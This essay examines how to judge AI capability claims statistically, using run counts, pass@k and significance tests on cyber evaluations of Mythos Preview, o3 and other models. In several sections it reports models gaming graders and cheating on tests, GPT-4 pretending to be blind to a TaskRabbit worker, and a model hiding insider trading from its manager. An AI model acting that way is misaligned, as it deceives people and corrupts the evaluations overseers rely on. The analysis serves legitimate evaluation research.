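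Other authors do give numbers, but their rules would treat a model that succeeds in 1% of its runs very differently. The strictest proposal comes from *AGI & LLM Reasoning*, a post by the GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage from around the world. It recommends running each prompt three to five times, in fresh sessions, and recognising a capability only if most of the runs succeed. For benchmarks, it would require success in all five. With five runs, a model with a 1% success rate would pass the majority rule about once in 100,000 evaluations.

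The post was a reaction to hype. A model had described a screenshot from Russian television by relating the war in Ukraine to the "Great Game", the nineteenth-century rivalry between Russia and the West in Central Asia. A researcher at the frontier of the field took this as a glimmer of general intelligence. On a second run, the model said the same words were the name of a website. On a third, it correctly identified them as the title of the talk show in the picture. Repetition was useful here because it showed that the first answer was not a success. That doesn't mean a real success has to happen more than half the time. The majority rule would probably reject Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the UK institute's 32-step attack in three runs out of ten, although nobody attributes those completions to lucky wording.

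Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a lower bar in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, which studies whether rewarding a model for correct answers during training gives it new capabilities or only brings out old ones. They count a problem as within a model's capability if its success rate is at least 12.5%, an average of one success in eight runs. Problems with a rate below about 2.3% belong to the "null set", where they treat success as effectively impossible. Rates in between are transitional.

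The 2.3% figure comes from a rule of thumb. An evaluator who sees no successes in n runs can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Wang and colleagues use 128 runs, so the 1% model falls in the null set. But that model has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 runs, so it's misleading to call its success impossible.

Their own theory gives another reason not to dismiss such a model. On a task with several steps, improvements at each step compound. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time finishes the task 0.24% of the time. If training raises the figure to 70% per step, it finishes 17% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a model with a 1% success rate on a 32-step task needs to improve from about 87% to 94% per step to reach the 12.5% threshold. A modest improvement could move a model from the null set to having a recognised capability.

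*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives the most lenient definition. It defines a model's accuracy as the probability that one attempt is correct, and its capability as whether a correct answer is among those it can produce. Because a language model gives some probability to every token, this definition also needs a cut-off, typically between 0.1% and 1%. In practice, the paper counts any success in 256 samples as showing the capability. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would pass this test 92% of the time. Someone guessing at random among 100 possible answers would do just as well, so the rule is only safe for tasks where a lucky success is very unlikely.

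The table shows how often a model with a given success rate would be recognised as capable under each rule. Wang and colleagues define capability by the true success rate, so under their definition that rate determines whether the model is capable.

| Rule | True rate 1% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 5 runs (GDELT Project) | almost never | 0.001% | 0.2% | 8% |
| Most of 5 runs (GDELT Project) | 0.001% | 0.9% | 16% | 68% |
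| True rate of at least 12.5% (Wang and colleagues) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Any of 256 runs (Kim and colleagues) | 92% | almost always | almost always | almost always |

All these rules also depend on what counts as one attempt. Suppose an attacker writes a scaffold that makes the model with a 1% success rate try up to 300 times, stopping when a program detects a success. If the tries are independent, the model and scaffold together succeed 95% of the time, so the attacker has a reliable tool even though the model is no more reliable on each try.

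UNIFORM shows that the concept of a capability has to include some minimum probability of success. The concept doesn't require that minimum to be as high as 50%, or even 12.5%, and the best figure depends on how many attempts a user can make and whether failures have consequences. Above the minimum, repeated success matters mainly as evidence. It helps to show that the first success wasn't an accident, and evaluators can use it to estimate the success rate.

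### Four kinds of claim

"The model can do it" may therefore express several claims. An existence claim is that a model has done something at least once, and so can do it. A rate claim is that it succeeds with a stated frequency under stated conditions. A comparative claim is that one model does better than another. An absence claim is that a model can't do the thing, or does it too rarely to matter.

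Fisher's criterion is stricter than necessary for showing that a model has completed an attack at least once. One real success shows that, even if the model fails in the next 50 runs. But from that success we can infer that the model "can" complete the attack only in Mandelkern's specific sense, which applies to that occasion.

Fisher's criterion applies to claims about rates without changes, as long as the evaluator states the rate she wants to rule out. Suppose she claims that a model succeeds in more than 10% of its runs. Her null hypothesis is that the rate is exactly 10%. She plans 40 runs and will count eight or more successes as significant. A model with a 10% success rate would reach eight only 4% of the time, while a model with a 30% rate would do so 94% of the time, so her procedure would rarely fail to detect a model that capable.

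Fisher's criterion also applies to comparisons between models. The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same success rate, much as Fisher's was that crossed and self-fertilised maize grow equally tall. Fisher's method for the cups of tea can test this. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs at the 32-step attack, and its newer version succeeded in six of ten. If those nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. These runs alone don't show that the newer version is better at the task. If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, each version would need roughly 40 runs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

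Anyone comparing models' capabilities also has to define "better." Kim and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with rewards for correct answers, and its accuracy on test questions rose from 62.6% to 74.8%. But it could no longer solve 16.7% of the questions that it had originally solved in only one to four of 256 samples. Harding and Sharadin add that a fair comparison may require different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one may lower another's performance.

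A claim that a model lacks a capability doesn't fit Fisher's criterion, because a significance test can reject a null hypothesis but can't prove it. Such a claim is even harder to support under Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model lacks a capability only if there are no background conditions in which it would reliably succeed. An evaluator can't try every condition, but she can support a narrower claim about the success rate, that it is below a stated figure in one particular set-up.

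## What a single successful run establishes

One argument holds that a single success is enough to show that a capability exists. If a model produces an outcome that nobody reaches by luck, such as control of a network, and someone verifies the result, then the model can do it, and more runs would only show how often it succeeds.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use a version of this argument to explain why they told an AI agent that they were testing it. They write that in a test of ability, "success on the task demonstrates the capability" whether or not the agent knew it was being tested. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, argue that if a model finds a previously unknown software flaw, the discovery "must be genuine", because the flaw can't have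 appeared in its training data.

The argument has a gap because luck isn't the only alternative to capability, and checking that an outcome occurred doesn't show how the model achieved it. If Fisher had put sugar in only the milk-first cups, the taster would have kept getting perfect scores however often he repeated the experiment, even if she couldn't taste whether the milk was poured first.

### Ruling out luck

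On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guesser is right 25% of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Correct answers to five different questions are much stronger evidence, since a guesser would get all five right only once in 1,024 attempts. The questions have to be different because a model with a groundless preference for option C may choose C every time it sees the same question, and will look knowledgeable if C happens to be right.

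A model can't realistically guess a long random flag in a hacking exercise. If the flag has 16 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are 16¹⁶ possible flags, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A model that submitted a million guesses would have roughly one chance in 18 trillion of finding the right one, so Fisher's worry about rare coincidences hardly applies. After one correct flag, ten more add almost nothing to the case against guessing. The same is true of a long working program, although the odds of writing one by accident are hard to estimate.

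Evaluators have to choose a flag that is hard to guess. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists guessing among the ways models tried to get around the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. A guess might succeed if the flag is short or made of ordinary words.

### Explanations that survive a rerun

A model that succeeds once may have memorised the answer. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had published. A model with internet access can also look the answer up. NIST searched its transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task with a solution it found online. Rerunning the test wouldn't expose either problem, because the weights still contain the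 same information and the web page is still there. Even changing the flag, the string a solver has to find, wouldn't catch a model that had memorised the method.

A model can look things up during a run and still be dangerous. Real attackers can also search the web, and a model that can find a published method and use it on a real server is a threat. But a write-up of a practice exercise won't help the model attack a network that nobody has written about.

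A run may be counted as a success because the grader is at fault. In a NIST test, models were supposed to exploit a known software flaw. Some knocked the target server offline instead, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, fell after its developers fixed two problems that had let agents cheat.

A rerun would help to expose a grader that is inconsistent, such as a language model that gives the same answer different marks on different occasions, but not one that always makes the same mistake. According to R&D World, METR found in 2025 that models such as OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in up to 100% of runs on some research tasks where they could see the scoring function. A test like that rarely fails to give a significant result, but the result is evidence of cheating rather than of the capability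 being tested.

The test environment may also contain a shortcut that its designers missed. The Decoder reports that the UK institute found unprompted cheating attempts at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If a model has no skill at a task but finds a shortcut in one run out of ten, its record will look the same as that of a model that has the skill and succeeds one time in ten. More runs will make the 10% figure more precise but won't show which model has the skill.

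Researchers can detect shortcuts by making a task impossible, so that a model can pass only by cheating. NIST mentions a study of this kind in which some leading models cheated in most cases. Breaking into the grading system may also be a dangerous capability, but it isn't the one the evaluator meant to test.

People sometimes help a model more than later accounts suggest. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) revisits a famous story from the document OpenAI published with GPT-4. The model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs), and it pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

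A rerun with the same help would probably come out the same way. Summerfield and colleagues also recall Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse who seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof. His trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out at the right moment, so Hans could have kept passing reruns with his trainer beside him. If a researcher improvises a hint during one run and gives none in the next, the model may fail the second time, and the evaluator will understand why only if somebody wrote the hint down.

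A successful run may be genuine even though the task was too easy to support the claim. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, programs that use a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants, for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The exploits ran in a test harness without Firefox's sandbox, which normally limits what an attacker can do after compromising the engine. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the crashes Mythos Preview started from, and that Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox.

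Those 181 successes rule out a fluke, but the tests ran without the sandbox, so Anthropic needs other evidence to show that the model can take over a fully protected browser. It says it has such evidence but is withholding the details until the browsers' makers have fixed the flaws. Bruce Schneier and David Lie raise a similar worry in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security. They argue that models perform best on software like the code they trained on, such as popular open-source projects, so successes there may not carry over to medical devices or industrial control systems.

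Reruns can do little to rule out a fault in the task. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the task has a flaw that lets any model pass every time. On a sound task, a skilled model passes half its runs and an unskilled one never passes. The skilled model then has a 52.5% chance of passing a single run and the unskilled one a 5% chance, so one success is 10.5 times as likely from the skilled model. The chance of ten successes out of ten is about 5.1% for the skilled model and 5% for the unskilled one, a ratio of only 1.02. In this case, a perfect record is weaker evidence of skill than one success, because even a skilled model would hardly ever pass all ten runs on a sound task. If the skilled model would pass a sound task every time, the ratio is 20 for both one success and ten out of ten, so the extra runs add no evidence of skill.

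### The product and its production

An evaluator can repeat either the product of a successful run or its production. When a model finds a flaw in a program, it often produces a file that makes the program crash. This file is the product, and anyone who has it and the program can reproduce the crash without the model. Repeating the production, which is the work of finding the flaw, means giving a fresh copy of the model the same task.

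Anthropic's team relied heavily on checking what the model produced. They used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. If the model claims to have found such a flaw, the tool can confirm it automatically. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 Firefox bugs they had sent to Mozilla from Claude Opus 4.6 turned out to be real.

A crash that recurs every time shows that the flaw exists, but not how often the model would find it. Anthropic reports that the model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in the course of a thousand runs, but the file that triggers the crash would work just as well if the model had found the flaw on its first run. An exploit can also be less repeatable than the model's ability to write one. Carlini and colleagues expect that two of their Linux exploits would stop working if someone rebuilt the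 system with different settings. The model might well be able to adapt them, but only another run could show that.

Some flaws don't cause a crash. A login page that lets people in without a password may run smoothly, and only someone who knows what the page is for can see the problem. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect automatic check doesn't work for such flaws, so a person has to judge whether the model is right.

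The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to check a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from an organisation with access to Mythos Preview. According to flyingpenguin's *Still No Evidence Mythos Better at Security Than Self-hosted LLMs*, they accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that the documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes, so there may not have been much left to find. The episode is poor evidence that the model is weak, but it shows that we can rely on a claim that someone checked the findings only if the checker is independent and knows the software.

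### Did the model discover the FreeBSD flaw or remember it?

Everyone agrees on what was produced in Anthropic's best-known case. On 26 March 2026, FreeBSD (2026) published a security advisory about a flaw in the part of its operating system that lets computers share files over a network. In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026), the developer who wrote the fix, credited Carlini with reporting the flaw and confirmed that it let an attacker without an account run code on the server. In April, Carlini and colleagues announced that Mythos Preview had found and exploited the flaw "fully autonomously", meaning that no human was involved after the initial request.

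flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) disputes that the model discovered the flaw, arguing that the model retrieved an old answer. By the blog's account, FreeBSD's code and a version maintained at MIT both descend from code written at the University of Michigan in 2000. MIT fixed the flaw in its version in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the code in 2008 without the fix, and the flaw remained for more than 17 years. The blog asserts that the model's training data included the 2007 fix.

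If this history is right, one step in Anthropic's argument fails. The flaw in FreeBSD can't have been in the training data if nobody knew about it, but the fix for the same flaw in related code could have been. The model could therefore have remembered the fix, though the history doesn't show that it did.

Retrieval of this kind would also be useful to an attacker, who doesn't care whether the model works out a flaw from first principles or recognizes that FreeBSD lacks a repair that MIT made. So the success still supports the claim that Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in real software, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the model can find flaws unlike any on record. Running the model on FreeBSD again couldn't show whether it worked out the flaw or recalled the 2007 fix, because a memory of that fix would help it every time. Comparing how often it finds flaws that resemble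 published ones with how often it finds flaws that don't would be more informative.

flyingpenguin also objected to the word "autonomously". In an update on 21 April, it passed on an explanation from Carlini. He had written the scaffold, pointed it at FreeBSD and started the experiment. The model found the flaw, and then wrote the exploit in a second scaffold that he had also built. This is broadly consistent with Anthropic's report, which describes the scaffold, but anyone who imagined a model choosing its own targets would have been wrong.

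Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own system for finding software flaws, raised a third objection. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave the flawed function to eight models, most of them small and cheap, and all eight spotted the problem. A reader then pointed out that one of them also reported a vulnerability in the corrected version. Fort tested six models three times on each version.

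| Model | Reported a flaw in the flawed code | Reported a flaw in the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

All six models flagged the flawed code every time, but three of them also flagged the corrected code every time, so their success is hardly evidence that they can tell unsafe code from safe code. Repeating the test on the flawed code alone would not have revealed this. Schneier and Lie point to this kind of result when they complain that Anthropic hasn't published a false-alarm rate for Mythos Preview.

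Fort's models also had an easier job. Mythos Preview found the function while scanning hundreds of files, whereas Fort acknowledges that he isolated it for his models. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the prompts contained hints. The other models' success bears on the claim that Mythos Preview is far ahead of them, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview lacks the capability.

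*System Over Model* describes AISLE's later tests of whether its scanner, running on six models, could flag the FreeBSD flaw without also flagging the corrected code. These tests come closer to repeating the original discovery, but they used different models and took place after the flaw had become public. Anthropic can still rerun the original test with the same weights and no internet access. A model trained on data from after March 2026, however, could find the flaw by recalling it from its training data.

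### Long tasks that evaluators run once

Some tasks are so long or expensive that evaluators run them only once. Kapoor and colleagues recommend "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and researchers study its logs closely instead of averaging over many runs. Their survey includes a two-week project, costing about $20,000, in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can execute.

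For their own first evaluation, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They gave it a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The evaluation cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that building and submitting the app, and the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

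People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four to Apple's rules, their own approval step before release and a software crash. They blame the agent for the fifth, because it forgot where to find login details they had already given it. They admit that not blaming the agent for the crash was a judgment call.

They argue that such evaluations are useful because average performance isn't always what matters. Policymakers who want early warning need to know the best an agent can do under favourable conditions, because that performance may soon be common. A benchmark with hundreds of runs can devote few resources to each, and it often counts a model as failing when a CAPTCHA or server fault stopped it. In a single, closely watched run, a researcher can clear the obstacle and record the intervention.

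Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge several drawbacks. Other teams can't reproduce the run exactly. One run per model is too few to rank the models, and a single success may show that a task is feasible but not how a typical attempt would go. When an agent uses the live internet, it's also hard to tell whether it is competent at that type of task or found a solution to the particular one online. They published their logs so that others could check their analysis, but this only allows people to re-examine the same run.

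The iPhone evaluation supports a narrow existence claim fairly well. Nobody submits a working app by luck, and the logs show what people contributed. Apple's review was a lenient test, though. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors, and the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. Approval therefore shows that the agent could get an app through review, but not that the app was good. Because the reviewers raised no substantive objections, the run provides no evidence about how the agent would respond to any.

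By Fisher's usual standard, one success in one planned run counts against a success rate below 5%, provided the researchers would have reported a failure. They did two dry runs first but stopped both before submitting anything to Apple.

For some harms, a success rate of 10% would be enough. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that agents might flood the App Store with spam. At $25 per submission, an agent that got one app in ten through review would cost a spammer about $250 per published app, excluding the one-off setup cost and the cost of checking for replies.

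The C compiler is a different case because the agents built it only once, but anyone can test it on thousands of programs. It passed 99% of a demanding set of tests designed for GCC, a standard compiler, and it could compile the Linux kernel. But it was less efficient than GCC with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Some observers saw months of expert work done in days, while others saw a compiler that no competent engineer would be proud of. Kapoor and colleagues trace the disagreement to uncertainty about what the project was meant to measure. They recommend that evaluators state what capability they are measuring and what would follow from a success. More tests would give a better idea of the compiler's quality, but not of how often the agents could build another.

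### What went wrong with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the most detailed warning against relying on striking single cases. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She seemed to have combined two words to name something new, as human speakers do, but she might have seen some water and a bird and signed for each. Showing her the same swan on the same water again wouldn't have settled which she had done, but showing her a swan on dry land might have. Researchers of that period also recorded the feats that impressed them most without working out how often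 an apt combination would occur by chance.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, initially hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for other apes in the African jungle. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange, with little or no grammar. After Terrace published these results in 1979, funders abandoned the field. Terrace had needed a full record, and a comparison with what a chimpanzee might do if it had merely learned that making lots of signs brings food. He didn't need more successes, because Nim already signed constantly.

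Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. They quote a study in which a model traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. The researchers call their single example "an existence proof" and decline to estimate how likely the behaviour is. Summerfield and colleagues don't object to that caution, but they note that later papers and news reports often treat preliminary findings as firmer than they are. They recommend that researchers include control conditions and report how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

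They also consider the objection that anecdotes are good enough for someone worried about the worst case. They answer that researchers have to find out whether a behaviour is replicable, because otherwise it may be random variation. In their example, a tennis player calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would show which.

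This answer is convincing for scheming, which depends partly on what a model tends to do and why. It is less convincing for a capability with a clear, checkable outcome, because a model is less likely to reach that outcome by accident than a tennis player is to make a bad call. A program can check a randomly generated flag, whereas someone had to interpret Washoe's signs. The ape researchers' errors are a greater risk in evaluations where a person has to judge the model's output, such as whether a false statement was a deliberate lie or whether a laboratory plan would have worked.

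## How many attempts lie behind a success

Terrace's full count of Nim's signs changed how people interpreted the most impressive ones. The number of attempts can also change what a model's success shows, even if a program has confirmed the success. Suppose a model breaks into a network on its only attempt. Its true success rate is probably above 2.5%, because a model with a lower rate would rarely succeed on a single attempt. If the model instead succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, the rate is almost certainly below 1%.

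A success also needs more careful checking when there were more attempts. Suppose a grader has a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing any given failed run. Over a thousand failed runs, the chance of at least one false success is 63%.

### Any success and every success

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

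pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a success rate of 1%, 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compare this with a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. Under the same assumptions, it equals pᵏ. They are interested in agents for businesses, which should succeed the first time a customer asks, whereas an attacker who can retry may need only one success.

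| Success rate of one run | All of 10 runs succeed | At least one of 10 | At least one of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost never | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | almost never | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.0006% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate these measures from n runs with c successes. The obvious method is to use c/n in place of p, but the resulting estimates of pass@k are too low on average. Milletarì and Kundu credit the standard estimator to a paper by Chen and colleagues. It considers every way of picking k of the n runs and takes the share that include at least one success:

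estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, so C(8, 4) is the 70 from the tea experiment. Suppose a model succeeds in three runs out of ten. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 21 of them include only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The obvious method gives 83%. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Three of the 45 possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 7%.

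These estimates are right on average, but any one of them can be wrong. With only seven failures, any eight of the ten runs must include a success, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The estimator also works only up to k = n, so estimating pass@300 from ten runs requires assuming a success rate and using the first formula.

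A single-run success rate averaged over many tasks doesn't alone show how many of them a model could solve with repeated attempts. The two imaginary models both averaged 1% over 100 hacking tasks, but one always solved the same task and the other solved every task 1% of the time. With 300 attempts at each task, the first would still solve only one, while the second would solve about 95.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

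Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The flaw turned up in a search of a thousand runs, which Carlini and colleagues say cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost under $50, but they note that this figure makes sense only "with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

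Someone who wanted that flaw would have had to pay for the search, but the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, they cost an average of at most $500 each.

The runs were attempts at different tasks, so one success in a thousand does not mean a success rate of 0.1%. Anthropic's scaffold asked each agent to concentrate on a different file, to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting bug, and the agents started with the most promising. Most of the agents were therefore concentrating on files other than the one where the bug was found.

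If only one agent worked on the file with the flaw and found it, that is one success in one relevant run, and the exact 95% interval for the success rate on that file is 2.5% to 100%. (The interval contains the rates that the result doesn't clearly contradict.) If all thousand agents worked on that file and only one found the flaw, the interval is 0.003% to 0.6%. The two ranges don't overlap, although the headline would be the same. To measure the rate, Anthropic would have to send many fresh agents to that one file. The flaw was also the most serious that the search found in OpenBSD, so it represents the best of a thousand runs, not a typical one.

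However, spreading runs over many targets is a good way to compare models. In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. The older Claude Opus 4.6 never got above grade 3. Mythos Preview's success rate was only about 0.14%, but if the models were equally good, all ten successes would come from the same model only about 0.2% of the time.

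Milletarì and Kundu's mathematics explains why one run per task can be enough for this purpose. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random and does N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate, which measures how much chance moves it, is

(τ² + v/N) / M

where τ² measures how much success rates differ between tasks, and v is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much runs of the same task differ. More tasks reduce both terms. More runs per task reduce only v/N. Even a perfect measurement of every task in the set would leave τ²/M, the uncertainty about tasks that nobody tried. But the 7,000 single runs can't show whether Mythos Preview would succeed again on any of the ten targets.

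### A hundred runs of o3

Unlike the OpenBSD search, an older case provides a full count of attempts at one task. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a 2025 test in which the security researcher Sean Heelan tried OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of Linux that shares files over a network. Under certain conditions, the program released a piece of memory and then kept using it, which can let an attacker take over. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code but no tools or scaffold, told it to look for this type of flaw, and ran the same request 100 times.

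It found the flaw in eight runs and concluded in another 66 that the code had no bug. Heelan counts the remaining 28 reports as false alarms. These figures sum to 102. He counts runs in the first two and "reports" in the last, so a couple of runs may have contained more than one report, but he doesn't explain the difference.

Eight successes in 100 runs give a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% for the success rate. The estimate of pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten runs of o3 produces a correct report, is 58%. That chance is worth less to someone who can't recognise the correct report. Heelan counted 28 false reports and eight true ones, so a person who believed every report would be wrong nearly four times out of five. If a program can test each report, finding the correct ones takes little effort. Heelan told a reader that with some way of verifying the output, it doesn't matter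 if 99% of it is nonsense.

Heelan ran the same test on two of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three runs out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan describes o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as eight against three would occur about 21% of the time. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is harder to attribute to chance, because on the same assumption a gap at least that large would occur about 0.7% of the time.

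Heelan then gave o3 a larger part of the same program, about 12,000 lines, for another 100 runs. It found the known flaw only once, down from eight times. If the extra code made no difference, a drop that large would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the extra code probably made the task harder. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. The flaw was real, and it's the one in his title. He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. It is true and important that o3 discovered an unknown flaw in Linux, but a reader who heard only that wouldn't know that most of the runs produced nothing useful.

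### Three runs out of ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its run counts from the start for the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed none of ten. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version from later in its training, completed six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed three of ten.

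Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a wide range of success rates. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. A model with the lowest rate would complete three or more of ten runs 2.5% of the time, and a model with the highest rate would complete three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Over many runs, Mythos Preview might therefore fail at this attack nine times out of ten, or succeed more than half the time.

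| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The existence claim doesn't depend on these intervals, but the comparison with Opus 4.6 is less secure. Fisher's exact test, which uses the same reasoning he applied to the cups of tea, takes the three completions as given and calculates how likely each split between the models would be if the model made no difference. Mythos Preview would have all three in 120 of the 1,140 possible arrangements, or 10.5%. Opus 4.6 would have all three equally often, and an evaluator who didn't know in advance which model was better should count that too, so p = 0.21. On completions alone, Mythos Preview would have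 needed five in ten runs to be significantly better than a model with none. Counting both directions also doubles the 18% chance for the newer checkpoint's lead over the April version, to p = 0.37.

AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. These averages reflect the difference between a run that failed at step 30 and one that failed at step 3. They suggest that the April result was more than three lucky runs against none, but they depend heavily on those same three runs. The three completed runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for its other seven runs, not far above Opus 4.6's 16. About four-fifths of the gap between the models comes from the completed runs.

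Whether the gap of six steps is significant depends on how much the runs varied. AISI's chart shows the range from the worst run to the best, which isn't a confidence interval. The published figures imply that Mythos Preview's runs had a standard deviation of at least 7 steps, because three of them completed 32 steps and the rest averaged 18. If Opus 4.6's runs varied as much, a standard test gives p of about 0.07. If their standard deviation was only 4 steps, p is about 0.03. The step counts strengthen the comparison without clearly settling it. A better test would use the step count for each run.

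The steps in a run form a chain, so a model that gets stuck at step 16 fails all the later ones for the same reason. Ten runs therefore provide only ten pieces of evidence, even though they contain 320 steps. Treating every step as a separate trial would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is. Mythos Preview would have 220 successes out of 320 and Opus 4.6 would have 160, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 500,000 comparisons.

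### Later results on the ranges

By August, one model had completed The Last Ones in seven runs out of ten. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, concludes that Kimi K3 performs far below the best US models on this range. Kimi K3 completed it in one run out of ten, which is significantly worse than seven in ten (p = 0.02) but not quite significantly worse than six in ten (p = 0.06), so a single run can determine whether the difference is significant.

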